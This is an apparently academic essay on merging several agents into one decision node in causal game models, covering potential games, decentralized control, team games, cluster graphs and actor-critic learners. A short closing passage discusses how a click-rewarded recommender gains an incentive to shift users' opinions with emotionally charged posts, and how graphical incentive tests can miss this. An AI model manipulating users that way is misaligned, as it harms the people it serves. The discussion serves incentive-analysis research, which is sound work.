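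Candogan and colleagues show that every finite game is the sum of a potential part, a nonstrategic part and a "harmonic" part. In two-player games, the potential part corresponds to the players' common interest and the harmonic part to a zero-sum conflict. Matching pennies, for example, has no potential part. In a two-player game with no potential part, if both players have the same number of actions, the only equilibrium is for each player to choose all actions with equal probability.

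A merged node would therefore have to choose each of the four pairs of coins with probability 1/4. An agent that maximises expected utility randomises only over equally good options, so all four pairs must have the same utility. Every other policy would then be just as rational. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that a constant utility makes no false predictions but no informative ones either.

Restricting D* to policies in which the two coins are independent doesn't help. Unless the utility is constant, the merged node can get a higher expected utility than equal odds give by changing the probability of heads for one coin or both.

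The same problem arises when the payoffs change. Suppose player 1 gains 3 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, while player 2's payoffs stay the same. Player 2 now shows heads with probability 1/3, and player 1 still does so with probability 1/2. All four pairs still occur, each with probability 1/6 or 1/3, so the merged node's utility must again be constant. An analyst can write a rule that gives D* the right probabilities for each set of payoffs, but would derive it by solving the players' game, without using the group's supposed goal.

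In this case, the merged node meets the requirement that a non-trivial agent behave differently in at least two contexts, because its probabilities change with the payoffs. This test would be more useful here if it also required the utility to rule out some policies.

### Why the potential is not a weighted sum of utilities

A more familiar way to give a group a goal is to add up its members' utilities. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave an argument for doing so. In the version that Mongin (1994) states, every individual maximises expected utility, and so does a social planner. The planner must also satisfy Pareto indifference, which means being indifferent between two options whenever all the individuals are. The planner's utility then has the form

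U = a₁U₁ + ... + aₙUₙ + b,

where the weights a₁, ..., aₙ and b are constants. Pareto indifference doesn't by itself make the weights positive. For that, the planner must also side with the individuals when they all prefer the same option.

Maximizing a positively weighted sum of the players' payoffs can't explain why both defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives both players more, so every such sum ranks it above mutual defection. With equal weights, the sum is 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 if only one player defects and 2 for mutual defection. The potential ranks these outcomes in the reverse order.

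The potential also violates Pareto indifference. Suppose one lottery leads to mutual cooperation with probability 3/4 and to mutual defection with probability 1/4. Under another, exactly one player defects, and each is equally likely to be the defector. Both lotteries give each player 2.5 on average, so both players are indifferent between them. The expected potential is 0.75 for the first lottery and 2 for the second, so the merged node strictly prefers the second.

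This is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, which is about a planner who meets Harsanyi's conditions, whereas the potential describes what separate agents do without a planner. A weighted sum of the agents' utilities is the right goal for D* only if something in the low-level model makes the agents act on it, as when countries use a voting rule that picks the pollution level with the highest summed utility.

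Philosophers and economists dispute whether the sum measures anything morally important. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) report that Amartya Sen criticised Harsanyi's theorems as hardly relevant to social ethics, but they defend a utilitarian reading. They start from a utilitarian ranking of options without risk and assume that it extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies the theorem's conditions. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses the objection that the utility numbers may have no connection to well-being, which the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection.

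A similar objection applies to merged models, because a player's choices do not determine the units of that player's utility. If player 1's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are doubled, he behaves as before. But the unweighted sum is now 9 for mutual cooperation and 10 if he defects alone, so a merged node that maximises the sum switches from the first outcome to the second. The analyst must justify the weights with something other than the players' behaviour in the game.

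### Groups that resemble none of their members

Many macroeconomic models make a similar merger, replacing all consumers with one "representative" consumer who maximises utility. Kirman (1992) argues in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* that this replacement is unjustified and usually misleading, even if every consumer does maximise utility.

One reason is that a group's preferences can have a different form from those of its members. Suppose two people decide together by adding up their utilities. For each year of delay, the first person multiplies the value of money by 0.5 and the second by 0.9. They can each have 10 now or 14 in a year. The first person values these options at 10 and 7, and the second at 10 and 12.6. The sums are 20 and 19.6, so the group takes the money now. If both payments are a year further away, the sums are 14 and 14.84, so the group prefers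 to wait for the larger payment. Once that year has passed, the group will prefer the smaller payment, although neither member's preference has changed.

Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, show that a population has a representative agent with the same preference structure only under strong restrictions. Individual utilities must be linear in the allocation, and any parameter that distinguishes people, such as risk aversion, must enter as a separate added term. According to *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone's Individual Preferences*, people who all fit one theory of decision-making may together behave as if a competing theory were true. An analyst should therefore not assume that D* has the same kind of utility function as the agents it replaces. Jørgensen and colleagues make this assumption for the countries in their voting experiment, but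 note that it is not guaranteed to fit.

A group can also hold a judgement that all its members reject. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit examine how groups form attitudes from those of their members. Suppose a board will buy a building only if it is affordable, sound and well located.

| | Affordable? | Sound? | Well located? | Buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
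| Member 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the three conditions and on the purchase itself, its judgements are inconsistent, because a majority accepts each condition but everyone opposes the purchase. It can avoid this by voting only on the conditions and drawing the conclusion from the results, but then it buys a building that no member thinks it should buy.

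According to Jørgensen and colleagues' summary, List and Pettit hold that a group can be an agent in its own right if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it and a capacity to process them, even if its members don't share its beliefs or desires. Mechanised abstraction requires only that the merged model predict correctly, not that the group have such internal states. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players never vote or combine their views, and the group's "goal" comes entirely from their separate incentives.

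The board's decision, by contrast, depends on its voting rule. If its members vote directly on the purchase instead, they unanimously reject it, even though their views of the building are the same. A merged model of the board must therefore either make D* respond to the voting rule or leave changes to that rule out of ω.

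## What happens to private information and the order of moves?

Most of the mergers so far involved agents who moved at the same time and knew the same things. But often one agent knows something another doesn't, or sees the result of another agent's action before choosing. An analyst who merges such agents has to decide what information the merged decision can depend on and when it occurs.

A small game shows the difficulty. Two agents share a payoff of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Agent 1 sees a private bit X1 and agent 2 sees a private bit X2. The bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Without communicating, agent 1 picks an action D1 and agent 2 picks an action D2, each 0 or 1. The table shows the condition their actions must meet for them to win.

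| | X2 = 0 | X2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 = 0 | Match | Match |
| X1 = 1 | Match | Differ |

In symbols, they win if D1 ⊕ D2 = X1 × X2, where ⊕ ("exclusive or") is 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ. Physicists call this the CHSH game.

The agents cannot win in all four cases. Let a₀ and a₁ be agent 1's actions on seeing 0 and 1, and let b₀ and b₁ be agent 2's. To win every time, they would need

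a₀ ⊕ b₀ = 0, a₀ ⊕ b₁ = 0, a₁ ⊕ b₀ = 0 and a₁ ⊕ b₁ = 1.

If we combine the four left sides with ⊕, every letter appears twice and cancels, which leaves 0. The right sides combine to 1. The four equations therefore contradict each other, so the agents lose in at least one of the four equally likely cases. They win 3/4 of the time if both always pick 0, so 3/4 is the maximum. Randomising doesn't help, even with a coin that both can see, because the result is an average over pairs of fixed rules, and no pair wins more than 3/4.

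The same argument shows that the number of lost cases is always odd. Each agent has four possible rules, so there are 16 pairs of rules. Eight pairs lose one case and the other eight lose three.

### Pooling what the agents know

The most obvious merged node has the pair (D1, D2) as its value and both bits as its information parents. It always wins by picking (1, 0) when both bits are 1 and (0, 0) otherwise. But its first action then depends on X2, which agent 1 cannot see, so pooling the information parents has given the merged node an ability that the group lacks.

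This merged node has 256 deterministic policies, because each policy assigns one of four pairs of actions to each of four cases. The separate agents can carry out only 16 of them, so the merger fails as a strong mechanised abstraction. It also fails the weaker test, since the two models give different results when nobody intervenes.

The pooled model still predicts the effects of policies correctly. If someone fixes both agents' rules, it gives the correct probability of winning. It is wrong only about what the group will choose, as was the model in which two fishing boats always went out.

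### Restricted policies and prescriptions

One way to repair the model is to keep both information parents but restrict D* to policies that factor by agent:

P(d1, d2 | x1, x2) = P(d1 | x1) × P(d2 | x2).

The two agents can carry out exactly these policies, so the merged node now wins at most 3/4 of the time. The framework of Jørgensen and colleagues allows this restriction, which is harmless here because the group could never follow the omitted policies.

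The restriction still makes sense if D* doesn't record the individual actions. If it records only whether they differ, for example, its deterministic policies must have the form f(X1) ⊕ g(X2). Of the 16 functions that turn two bits into one, eight have this form, and X1 × X2 is not among them.

Alternatively, D* can choose before the agents see their bits. It then has no information parents, and its value is a pair of prescriptions, one for each agent. A prescription is a function from an agent's private observation to its action. For one bit there are four: always pick 0, always pick 1, copy the bit, or flip it. Each agent applies its prescription mechanically. D* has the same 16 options as the separate agents have together, so again it wins at most 3/4 of the time.

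For each of the four cases, some pair of prescriptions loses that case and wins the other three.

| Bits in the lost case (X1, X2) | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Copies | Flips |
| 0, 1 | Always picks 0 | Copies |
| 1, 0 | Copies | Always picks 0 |
| 1, 1 | Always picks 0 | Always picks 0 |

This gives the answer for any joint distribution of the bits. The agents must lose at least one case and can choose which, so they give up the least likely one. Their best chance of winning is

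1 − min P(x1, x2).

With probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, they can win 90% of the time. Restricted policies and prescriptions both give this result, because both contain the same 16 pairs of rules. The pooled node still predicts a win rate of 100%.

The pooled node gives the right winning rate if one of the cases never occurs. Suppose the bits are never both 0 and the other three cases are equally likely. The agents then win every time if agent 1 copies its bit and agent 2 flips its own, even though an agent who sees a 1 doesn't know the other's bit. An analyst who tested the pooled model only on this distribution would find no error in the winning rate, but the model would fail once an intervention made it possible for both bits to be 0.

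Neither repair solves the problem of surplus equilibria that arose in Hi-Lo. Suppose case (0, 0) has probability 0.1, (1, 1) has 0.2, (0, 1) has 0.3 and (1, 0) has 0.4. If both agents always pick 0, they win 80% of the time, and neither can do better by changing only its own rule. The best pair of rules wins 90% of the time. The merged node would choose the best pair, so the models agree only if something leads the separate agents to choose it too.

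### Where the information structure goes

The low-level graph shows what each agent doesn't know, because it has no arrow from X2 to D1 or from X1 to D2. With restricted policies, both bits have arrows to D*, and only the list of permitted policies shows that agent 1 cannot see X2. Someone who looked at the graph without the list would conclude that the decision-maker knows both bits.

With prescriptions, this fact is part of the values of D*, since each prescription is a function with a specified input. The graph can also keep D1 and D2 as ordinary variables, with arrows from D* and X1 to D1 and from D* and X2 to D2.

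Suppose agent 2 now also sees X1. This adds one arrow to the low-level graph. Agent 2 then has 16 possible rules instead of four, so both repaired models need 64 pairs instead of 16. With the best pair, agent 1 always picks 0, agent 2 picks X1 × X2, and they win every time. With restricted policies, the high-level graph is the same before and after this change.

Prescriptions don't fit directly into the definition of mechanised abstraction, because the value mapping τ translates actions and the same action can come from different prescriptions. An agent who sees 0 and picks 0 could be copying what it sees or could always pick 0. The analyst first has to add a variable to the low-level model for each agent's chosen rule, and then merge those variables instead of the actions.

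The two versions also differ in which actions the analyst can force. With restricted policies, do(D* = (1, 0)) sets both actions whatever the bits are. With prescriptions, an intervention on D* sets both rules, and the analyst can still force D1 alone because D1 remains in the model. The model with prescriptions therefore keeps more of what happened, but it is hardly simpler than the original.

### The common-information approach

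Prescriptions come from control theory, where several controllers may run one system while seeing different data. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) introduced the general method in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*. They imagine a coordinator who knows only the information that all the controllers share. The coordinator chooses a prescription for each controller, which the controller then applies to its private information.

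Suppose the two agents hear a public announcement, A or B with equal probability, before they act. They learn from it how likely each pair of bits is.

| Announcement | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Best prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Both always pick 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Agent 1 copies, agent 2 flips |

On average, each pair of bits has probability 1/4, so agents who ignored the announcement would win at most 75% of the time. If the coordinator picks prescriptions after hearing the announcement, the agents win 90% of the time. The announcement, unlike the private bits, is an information parent of D*.

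The approach also shortens the search for the best policies. Each agent's rule must cover four combinations of announcement and bit, which gives 16 rules per agent and 256 pairs of rules. The coordinator can treat announcements A and B as separate problems with 16 pairs of prescriptions each, which leaves 32 pairs to check. Nayyar and colleagues give the same count for a similar example.

Their full method covers systems that change over time. In every round, each controller has a new private observation, a private memory and access to a shared memory. After acting, it sends part of its private data to the shared memory under a fixed protocol. The method has five steps:

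1. Define a coordinator who sees the shared memory and chooses prescriptions in every round.
2. Show that the coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of one decision-maker acting over time with incomplete evidence. The hidden state consists of the state of the system and all the private data. The coordinator's "actions" are prescriptions.
3. Solve this problem by working backwards from the last round. The coordinator needs to remember only a probability distribution over the hidden state.
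4. Prove that every strategy of the coordinator corresponds to a set of strategies for the controllers with the same expected cost, and the reverse.
5. Translate the solution into a rule for each controller, which uses its private data and the coordinator's probability distribution.

No one has to act as the coordinator, because its choices depend only on what everyone knows. Each controller can calculate those choices and then follow its own prescription.

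Suppose the agents play the two-bit game twice with the same fair bits, and both actions become public after the first round. If agent 1 copies its bit, X1, and agent 2 picks 0, they win the first round with probability 3/4, and the coordinator learns X1 from agent 1's action. In the second round, both agents pick 0 if X1 is 0. If X1 is 1, agent 1 picks 0 and agent 2 copies X2. They always win the second round, so they expect 1.75 wins in total.

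If both agents pick 0 in the first round instead, they also win it with probability 3/4 but reveal nothing, so they can expect only 1.5 wins in total. The coordinator must therefore consider what each prescription will reveal as well as its immediate payoff. It must also remember its prescriptions to interpret the actions it sees, because an action of 0 reveals the agent's bit if the agent was copying it, but not if the agent always picks 0.

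*Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) notes that earlier researchers had used versions of this idea for particular patterns of communication. In one such pattern, every controller learns the whole state of the system after a delay. Nayyar and colleagues cover many of these patterns with a single model.

The equivalence in step 4 translates policies in both directions, which is much of what a strong mechanised abstraction needs. It doesn't show that agents who choose separately will find the coordinator's solution. Nayyar and colleagues distinguish their method from improving the controllers' strategies one at a time, which may reach only a person-by-person optimum.

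### What the merged node has to search through

If an agent has k actions and m possible private observations, it has kᵐ prescriptions. With two actions and one private bit, it has four. With ten private bits instead of one, it has 1,024 possible observations and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ prescriptions, a number with more than 300 digits.

Sharing information reduces this number. Suppose each observation and each action is a single bit, and the agents share both after a delay of s rounds. An agent's private data then consist of its current observation and its observations and actions from the previous s − 1 rounds.

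| Delay in rounds | Private bits per agent | Prescriptions per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 256 |
| 3 | 5 | About 4.3 billion |

If the agents never share anything and remember everything, the number grows without limit as the game continues.

The difficulty comes partly from the problem itself. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning for even two agents with different observations is NEXP-complete when the number of rounds is limited. This means no algorithm can solve every such problem in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem's description. The comparable problem for one agent is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is easier. Merging the agents doesn't remove this gap, because the merged decision-maker has many more options in each round.

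Even a problem with two agents who each act once can be hard. In 1968, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published such a problem as a counterexample to the idea that simple systems have simple solutions. Agent 1 sees a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. It can shift the number by any amount d, for a penalty of 0.04d². Agent 2 sees the shifted number plus random noise with standard deviation 1, and guesses the shifted number. Both agents try to minimize the sum of the penalty and the squared error of the guess.

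If one decision-maker saw and remembered everything, a linear rule would be optimal. With two agents, the best pair of linear rules has an average loss of 0.96. Now suppose agent 1 shifts every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. The shifts produce an average loss of about 0.404. Agent 1's action also serves partly as a message, because agent 2 can almost always tell which of the two numbers it is looking at. The total loss is therefore less than half that of the best linear pair.

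A merged node with pooled information would predict a cost of 0, since it could leave the number alone and then report it exactly. Radner's theorem on convex team problems doesn't apply here, because agent 1's policy influences what agent 2 observes. Nayyar and colleagues note that linear rules (possibly with an added constant) are again optimal in such systems if the information is "partially nested", which roughly means that if agent 1's action affects what agent 2 sees, agent 2 also knows what agent 1 knew.

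### Teams that face an opponent

When an opponent can respond to the team's policies, the analyst must also know how the agents can randomise. This setting goes back to *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997), in which several agents share a payoff and a single opponent receives its negative.

Suppose an opponent chooses the bits in the two-bit game. The opponent knows the agents' policies but not how any random choices will turn out. If both agents always pick 0, the opponent deals two 1s and they always lose.

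The agents do better with a coin that both can see but the opponent can't. Two tosses select one of the four pairs of prescriptions in the earlier table, each with probability 1/4. The agents then lose with probability 1/4 on every pair of bits, so they win 3/4 of the time whatever the opponent does.

With only private coins, the agents cannot guarantee a probability of winning above 1/2. Let s₀ be the probability that agent 1 picks 0 minus the probability that it picks 1 when it sees a 0, and define s₁ likewise for when it sees a 1. Let t₀ and t₁ be the same quantities for agent 2. The probability of winning is (1 + sᵢtⱼ)/2 in the three cases where the actions must match, and (1 − s₁t₁)/2 in the case where they must differ. To win more than half the time in every case, the agents would need s₀t₀, s₀t₁ and s₁t₀ to be positive and s₁t₁ to be negative. The product of these four terms would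 then be negative, but it equals (s₀s₁t₀t₁)², which cannot be negative. The agents can guarantee exactly 1/2 if each picks its action by tossing a fair private coin.

| What the agents have | Fair bits | Opponent chooses the bits |
|---|---|---|
| Both see both bits | 1 | 1 |
| Private bits and a shared coin | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Private bits and private coins | 3/4 | 1/2 |

The shared coin doesn't help when there is no opponent, but against one it raises the guaranteed winning rate from 1/2 to 3/4. A merged node that can randomise over pairs of prescriptions has such a coin built in. If the real agents don't have one, the model again includes an ability they lack.

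Restricting D* to independent randomisation doesn't fix the merger in this game, because the merged game then has no equilibrium. For any odds the opponent chooses for the bits, D* has a pair of prescriptions that wins at least 3/4 of the time, but the opponent can hold any permitted policy to 1/2 or less. In an equilibrium, D* would therefore have to win at least 3/4 of the time and at most 1/2, which is impossible. The original game does have an equilibrium, in which both agents toss private coins and the opponent deals any bits. Neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone, but D* would gain by changing both policies at once.

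The minimax theorem rules out this situation in ordinary finite two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. In those games, the most one player can guarantee equals the least the other can hold it to. Here the agents can guarantee only 1/2, but the least the opponent can hold them to is 3/4, which it does by dealing fair bits. The lecture notes *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) point out that the theorem can fail for teams that cannot correlate their actions.

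The problem can arise without private information. Suppose two guards can stop an attacker only if both are at the site the attacker chooses. With ten sites, they can guarantee a 1/10 chance of success if they share a random choice of site, but only 1/100 if they choose independently. *Team–maxmin equilibrium* (2016) studies such losses for security teams that cannot synchronise their actions.

*Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players* (2025) describes a team that can communicate throughout the game as equivalent to one player who remembers everything, and a team that can coordinate only before the game as equivalent to one player with imperfect recall. In the two-bit game, the player with imperfect recall would see X1, choose D1, forget X1, and then see X2 and choose D2. This description needs two decision nodes, although both belong to the same player.

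Communication also affects how hard the game is to solve. According to the 15-888 notes, it can be solved in polynomial time if the team can communicate privately during play. For teams that cannot coordinate at all, *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games* reports that finding an exact Nash equilibrium is complete for the class CLS, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for CLS-complete problems.

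### When merging creates a loop

So far, the agents in the two-bit game have chosen without seeing any effect of each other's current action. Now suppose agent 1 moves first and a lamp L is meant to light if D1 is 1. Agent 2 sees the lamp and its own bit before choosing D2. The bits are fair, and there is no opponent.

With a reliable lamp, the agents can win every time. Agent 1 copies its bit. Agent 2 picks 0 if its bit is 1, and otherwise picks 1 exactly when the lamp is on. This plan fails only when X2 is 0 and the lamp shows the wrong signal, so if the lamp is wrong 10% of the time, the agents win with probability 0.95. No plan does better, because such a lamp is equivalent to one that works with probability 0.8 and otherwise gives a random signal. Even if the agents always win when the lamp works, they can win at most 3/4 of the time when the signal is random, so their chance of winning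 is at most 0.8 + 0.2 × 3/4 = 0.95.

If the analyst merges the two actions into D*, the graph has an arrow from D* to the lamp, because agent 1 controls the lamp, and an arrow from the lamp to D*, because agent 2 observes it. These two arrows form a loop, although no variable in the original game influences itself.

Jørgensen and colleagues allow loops among the mechanism nodes but not among the object-level variables, where a loop can leave the model with no solution or more than one. Suppose the lamp is reliable and D* can use it when choosing both actions. If D* follows the rule "set D1 to the opposite of the lamp", no value of D1 is consistent with the model, while under "set D1 equal to the lamp" both values are. Neither rule is available in the original game, where agent 1 acts before the lamp does anything.

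Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Effect Identification in Cluster DAGs*, draw an arrow from one cluster of variables to another if any variable in the first directly causes any variable in the second. A grouping of variables into clusters is admissible if the resulting graph has no loops.

One example concerns the blood pressure drug lisinopril. The drug affects sleep, blood pressure affects the patient's other illnesses, and medication history affects who takes the drug. An analyst might put sleep and blood pressure in one cluster, and age, other illnesses and medication history in another. This creates a loop, because the drug influences the first cluster, which influences the second, which influences the drug. Taking medication history out of the second cluster removes the loop.

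If D1 and D2 form the only cluster with more than one variable, merging them creates a loop exactly when a path of arrows leads from one decision to the other through a variable outside the cluster. A direct arrow from D1 to D2 doesn't create a loop, because it disappears inside D*. Whether the merger is allowed therefore depends on whether the model includes the lamp as a separate variable or has agent 2 see D1 directly, which is allowed.

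For an admissible grouping, Anand and colleagues prove that some model with one variable per cluster, which keeps the values of all the cluster's members, makes the same predictions about the clusters as the original model, including under interventions. *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2024) connects these cluster graphs to constructive abstractions. These results take the equations as given, so they apply to D* once the agents' policies are fixed. They don't show that D* would choose the same policies as the agents.

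### Removing the loop

The analyst can include the lamp in the cluster, so that D* stands for D1, L and D2 together. In general, the smallest cluster that works contains both decisions and every variable on a path of arrows between them. In a long negotiation where each offer responds to the last, this cluster could contain most of the model.

Absorbing the lamp has two drawbacks. First, the merged model can no longer predict what happens if someone repairs the lamp. A repair raises the agents' winning rate from 0.95 to 1, but the intervention mapping ω translates only interventions on whole clusters, and a repair changes the lamp while leaving the agents free to respond. Second, D* now includes a variable that nobody chooses, the lamp. If policies for D* could set the lamp freely, the agents would always win. The analyst therefore has to allow only policies that match the real lamp's error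 rate, just as the policies had to respect what each agent could see.

The other remedy is to merge policies instead of actions. D* picks a prescription for each agent before the game starts. Agent 2's prescription now covers four combinations of bit and lamp, so there are 16 possible prescriptions for agent 2 and 4 for agent 1, and D* chooses among 4 × 16 = 64 pairs. The graph has arrows from D* to D1 and D2, from D1 to the lamp, and from the lamp to D2. No arrow leads back to D*, so there is no loop.

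The analyst can still use this model to answer questions about the lamp. Suppose someone reverses the wiring of a reliable lamp. If the agents don't know about the change, their old plan fails whenever X2 is 0, so they win half the time. If they know, agent 2 reverses how it reads the lamp and they always win. The analyst gets the first result by changing the lamp's rule and holding D* fixed, and the second by changing the rule and letting D* respond.

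A merged node that chooses whole plans may leave some of the agents' responses undetermined. In the version of Hi-Lo with a leader, the plans "agent 1 picks 1 and agent 2 copies" and "both pick 1 whatever happens" each give a payoff of 2, so D* is indifferent between them. But if someone unexpectedly forces agent 1 to pick 0, the payoff is 1 under the first plan and 0 under the second. To predict the result, the analyst must also require the plan to be optimal after moves that depart from it, as subgame perfection does for separate agents.

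An analyst who doesn't need a single node can give the coordinator a new decision in every round, as Nayyar and colleagues do. Each decision then depends only on earlier events, so there is no loop.

Another option is to keep the loop and change the rules for reasoning about it. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (Yvernes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) extends the method of Anand and colleagues to any grouping, provided that the detailed graph has no loops. A loop between clusters is acceptable if at least one of them contains several variables. The rules allow only those conclusions about interventions that hold in every detailed graph consistent with the clusters.

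In the lamp example, the loop between D* and L is acceptable because D* contains two decisions. One of them must come before the lamp and the other after it, but the cluster graph doesn't show which agent moved first. The extended rules can help an analyst work out the effects of interventions, but they don't specify what information is available for each decision in D*.

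## When can an agent be left out of the model instead of merged?

The mergers so far put every agent's decision or policy inside D*. Sometimes an analyst can instead drop one agent from the model and still predict what the rest of the system does. Jørgensen and colleagues show this for the actor-critic learner, a common design in reinforcement learning, where an AI system learns from rewards. The learner's critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and its actor picks the action with the highest prediction.

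*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) models an actor and a critic in a one-step task. The actor chooses an action A, which influences a state S, which in turn influences the reward R. The critic chooses Q, a list with one predicted reward for each action. The actor's utility is the prediction for the action it takes, Y = Q(A). The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², so it does best when that prediction is accurate. Neither the actor nor the critic has R as its utility.

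### The incentive puzzle

But the system as a whole behaves as if it were steering the state to get more reward. *Discovering Agents* examines why a standard test for incentives can miss this.

The test comes from *Agent Incentives* (2021), which defines when an agent with a single decision D has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X. The agent has this incentive if, under every optimal policy, its expected utility would change if X responded to some other choice d while everything else still responded to the agent's actual choice. The graph shows whether the incentive is possible, because it requires a path of arrows from D through X to the agent's utility. If X doesn't influence the agent's utility, any change to X is a side effect, and the agent has no incentive to control X even if every optimal policy changes it.

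Neither the actor nor the critic passes this test for the state, S. The actor's action influences S, but S leads only to R and the critic's utility, not to the actor's utility, Y. The critic's utility depends on S, but no arrow leads from the critic's decision, Q, to S. Neither can intentionally cause S either, because according to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility.

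Kenton and colleagues credit the problem to Christiano, who in 2019 questioned incentive analysis with a diagram in which the critic is the only agent and the actor's choice is a chance variable. They reply that the diagram is wrong because the actor is also an agent, which they define as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. But the test was designed for one agent, so it doesn't apply to the corrected diagram, and they call for a version that captures the combined influence of A and Q. Everitt, Carey and colleagues had already listed an extension to several agents as future work in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*.

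The mechanism nodes show how this joint influence works. The critic's policy responds to S̃, the rule by which actions lead to states, and the actor's policy responds to S̃ only through the critic's policy. The critic tracks how actions affect reward but cannot choose an action itself, so the actor makes that choice using only the critic's predictions.

Kenton and colleagues also draw a coarser diagram with one agent and only the variables A, S and R. They call it accurate without proving it, and Jørgensen and colleagues supply the proof.

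### Removing the critic from the equations

Actions, states and rewards are all 0 or 1. The low-level mechanism nodes have these values:

- R̃ = (r₀, r₁), the chance of a reward in state 0 and in state 1.
- S̃ = (s₀, s₁), the chance of reaching state 1 after action 0 and after action 1.
- Q̃ = (q₀, q₁), where q₀ = (1 − s₀)r₀ + s₀r₁ and q₁ = (1 − s₁)r₀ + s₁r₁.
- Ã = 1 if q₀ ≤ q₁, and Ã = 0 otherwise.

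The critic's values are the true chances of a reward after each action. These predictions minimize expected squared error, because if the true chance is p, predicting q gives an expected squared error of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The rules for Y and W never change.

The high-level model has only A*, S* and R*. The nodes R̃* and S̃* work as before, and the agent's policy is

Ã* = 1 if (1 − s₀)r₀ + s₀r₁ ≤ (1 − s₁)r₀ + s₁r₁, and Ã* = 0 otherwise.

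Geiger and colleagues call this kind of removal marginalisation. It deletes variables and links their parents directly to their children, whereas merging combines a group of variables into one. The parents of Q̃ are S̃ and R̃, and its child is Ã, so substituting the critic's equation into the actor's gives Ã* direct arrows from S̃* and R̃*.

The substitution works because the critic's equation doesn't contain the actor's policy. In the battle of the sexes, player 2's policy does depend on player 1's, so substituting it into player 1's equation would make player 1's policy a function of itself. Player 2 cannot be left out in this way, because a lone decision-maker cannot reproduce the game's several equilibria.

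### Why the smaller model passes

Proposition 17 of Jørgensen and colleagues states that the smaller model is a strong mechanised abstraction and that its agent plays a best response with reward as its utility. The mappings τ and ω leave the values for A, S and R unchanged, and Q, Y and W belong to no cluster. The proof has three steps:

1. Every high-level setting must have a low-level counterpart. This holds because the matching nodes have the same possible values and ω leaves them unchanged.
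2. The two models must agree after every intervention that ω translates. If someone sets S̃ and R̃, the critic recalculates its values and the actor compares them. The high-level agent makes the same comparison directly, so it picks the same action. If someone sets Ã, the action is the same in both models by construction. The rules for S and R are also the same, so the chances of each state and reward match.
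3. The high-level agent must maximise expected reward in every context. The two sides of its inequality are the expected rewards from actions 0 and 1, so it always picks an action with the highest expected reward.

Suppose the chance of state 1 is 0.2 after action 0 and 0.7 after action 1, and the chance of a reward is 0.1 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. The critic's values are then

q₀ = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 and q₁ = 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66,

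so both models choose action 1. The table shows what happens after several interventions.

| Intervention | Critic's values | Actor's choice | One-agent model's choice | Chance of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26, 0.66 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Swap the two chances in S̃ | 0.66, 0.26 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Swap the two chances in R̃ | 0.74, 0.34 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Swap both pairs | 0.34, 0.74 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
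| Force action 0 | 0.26, 0.66 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Swap the critic's values | 0.66, 0.26 | 0 | No counterpart | 0.26 |

The one-agent model also resolves the puzzle about incentives. A path now leads from A* through S* to R*, which is the agent's utility. If the agent chose action 1 but the state responded as if it had chosen action 0, the expected reward would fall from 0.66 to 0.26, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the state. In the two-agent model, the same change to the state would leave the actor's utility at 0.66, because Y depends only on the action and the critic's prediction.

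### When to trust the graphical test

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical test is reliable only if every mechanism node with incoming arrows belongs to a decision. The one-agent model meets this condition, because only Ã* responds to other mechanism nodes. Christiano's diagram violates it, because it treats A as a chance variable even though Ã responds to Q̃.

The same problem can arise in a recommender system that earns reward for clicks. The system has an incentive to influence users' opinions, for example by showing posts that stir strong emotions and so make clicks easier to predict. *Agent Incentives* proposes instead rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. The graph then has no path from the recommendation through the user's later opinions to the reward.

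But Kenton and colleagues point out that the click model may have learned from users already influenced by earlier recommendations. If recommendations began to change opinions differently, the click model would learn different predictions and the recommender would adapt to them. The click model then plays much the same role as the critic, and the graphical test misses the recommender's influence on opinions. *Agent Incentives* suggests training the click model to predict the clicks each post would get if the system offered that post on its own. This avoids the problem only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked before recommendations influenced them.

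### Corrupting the critic

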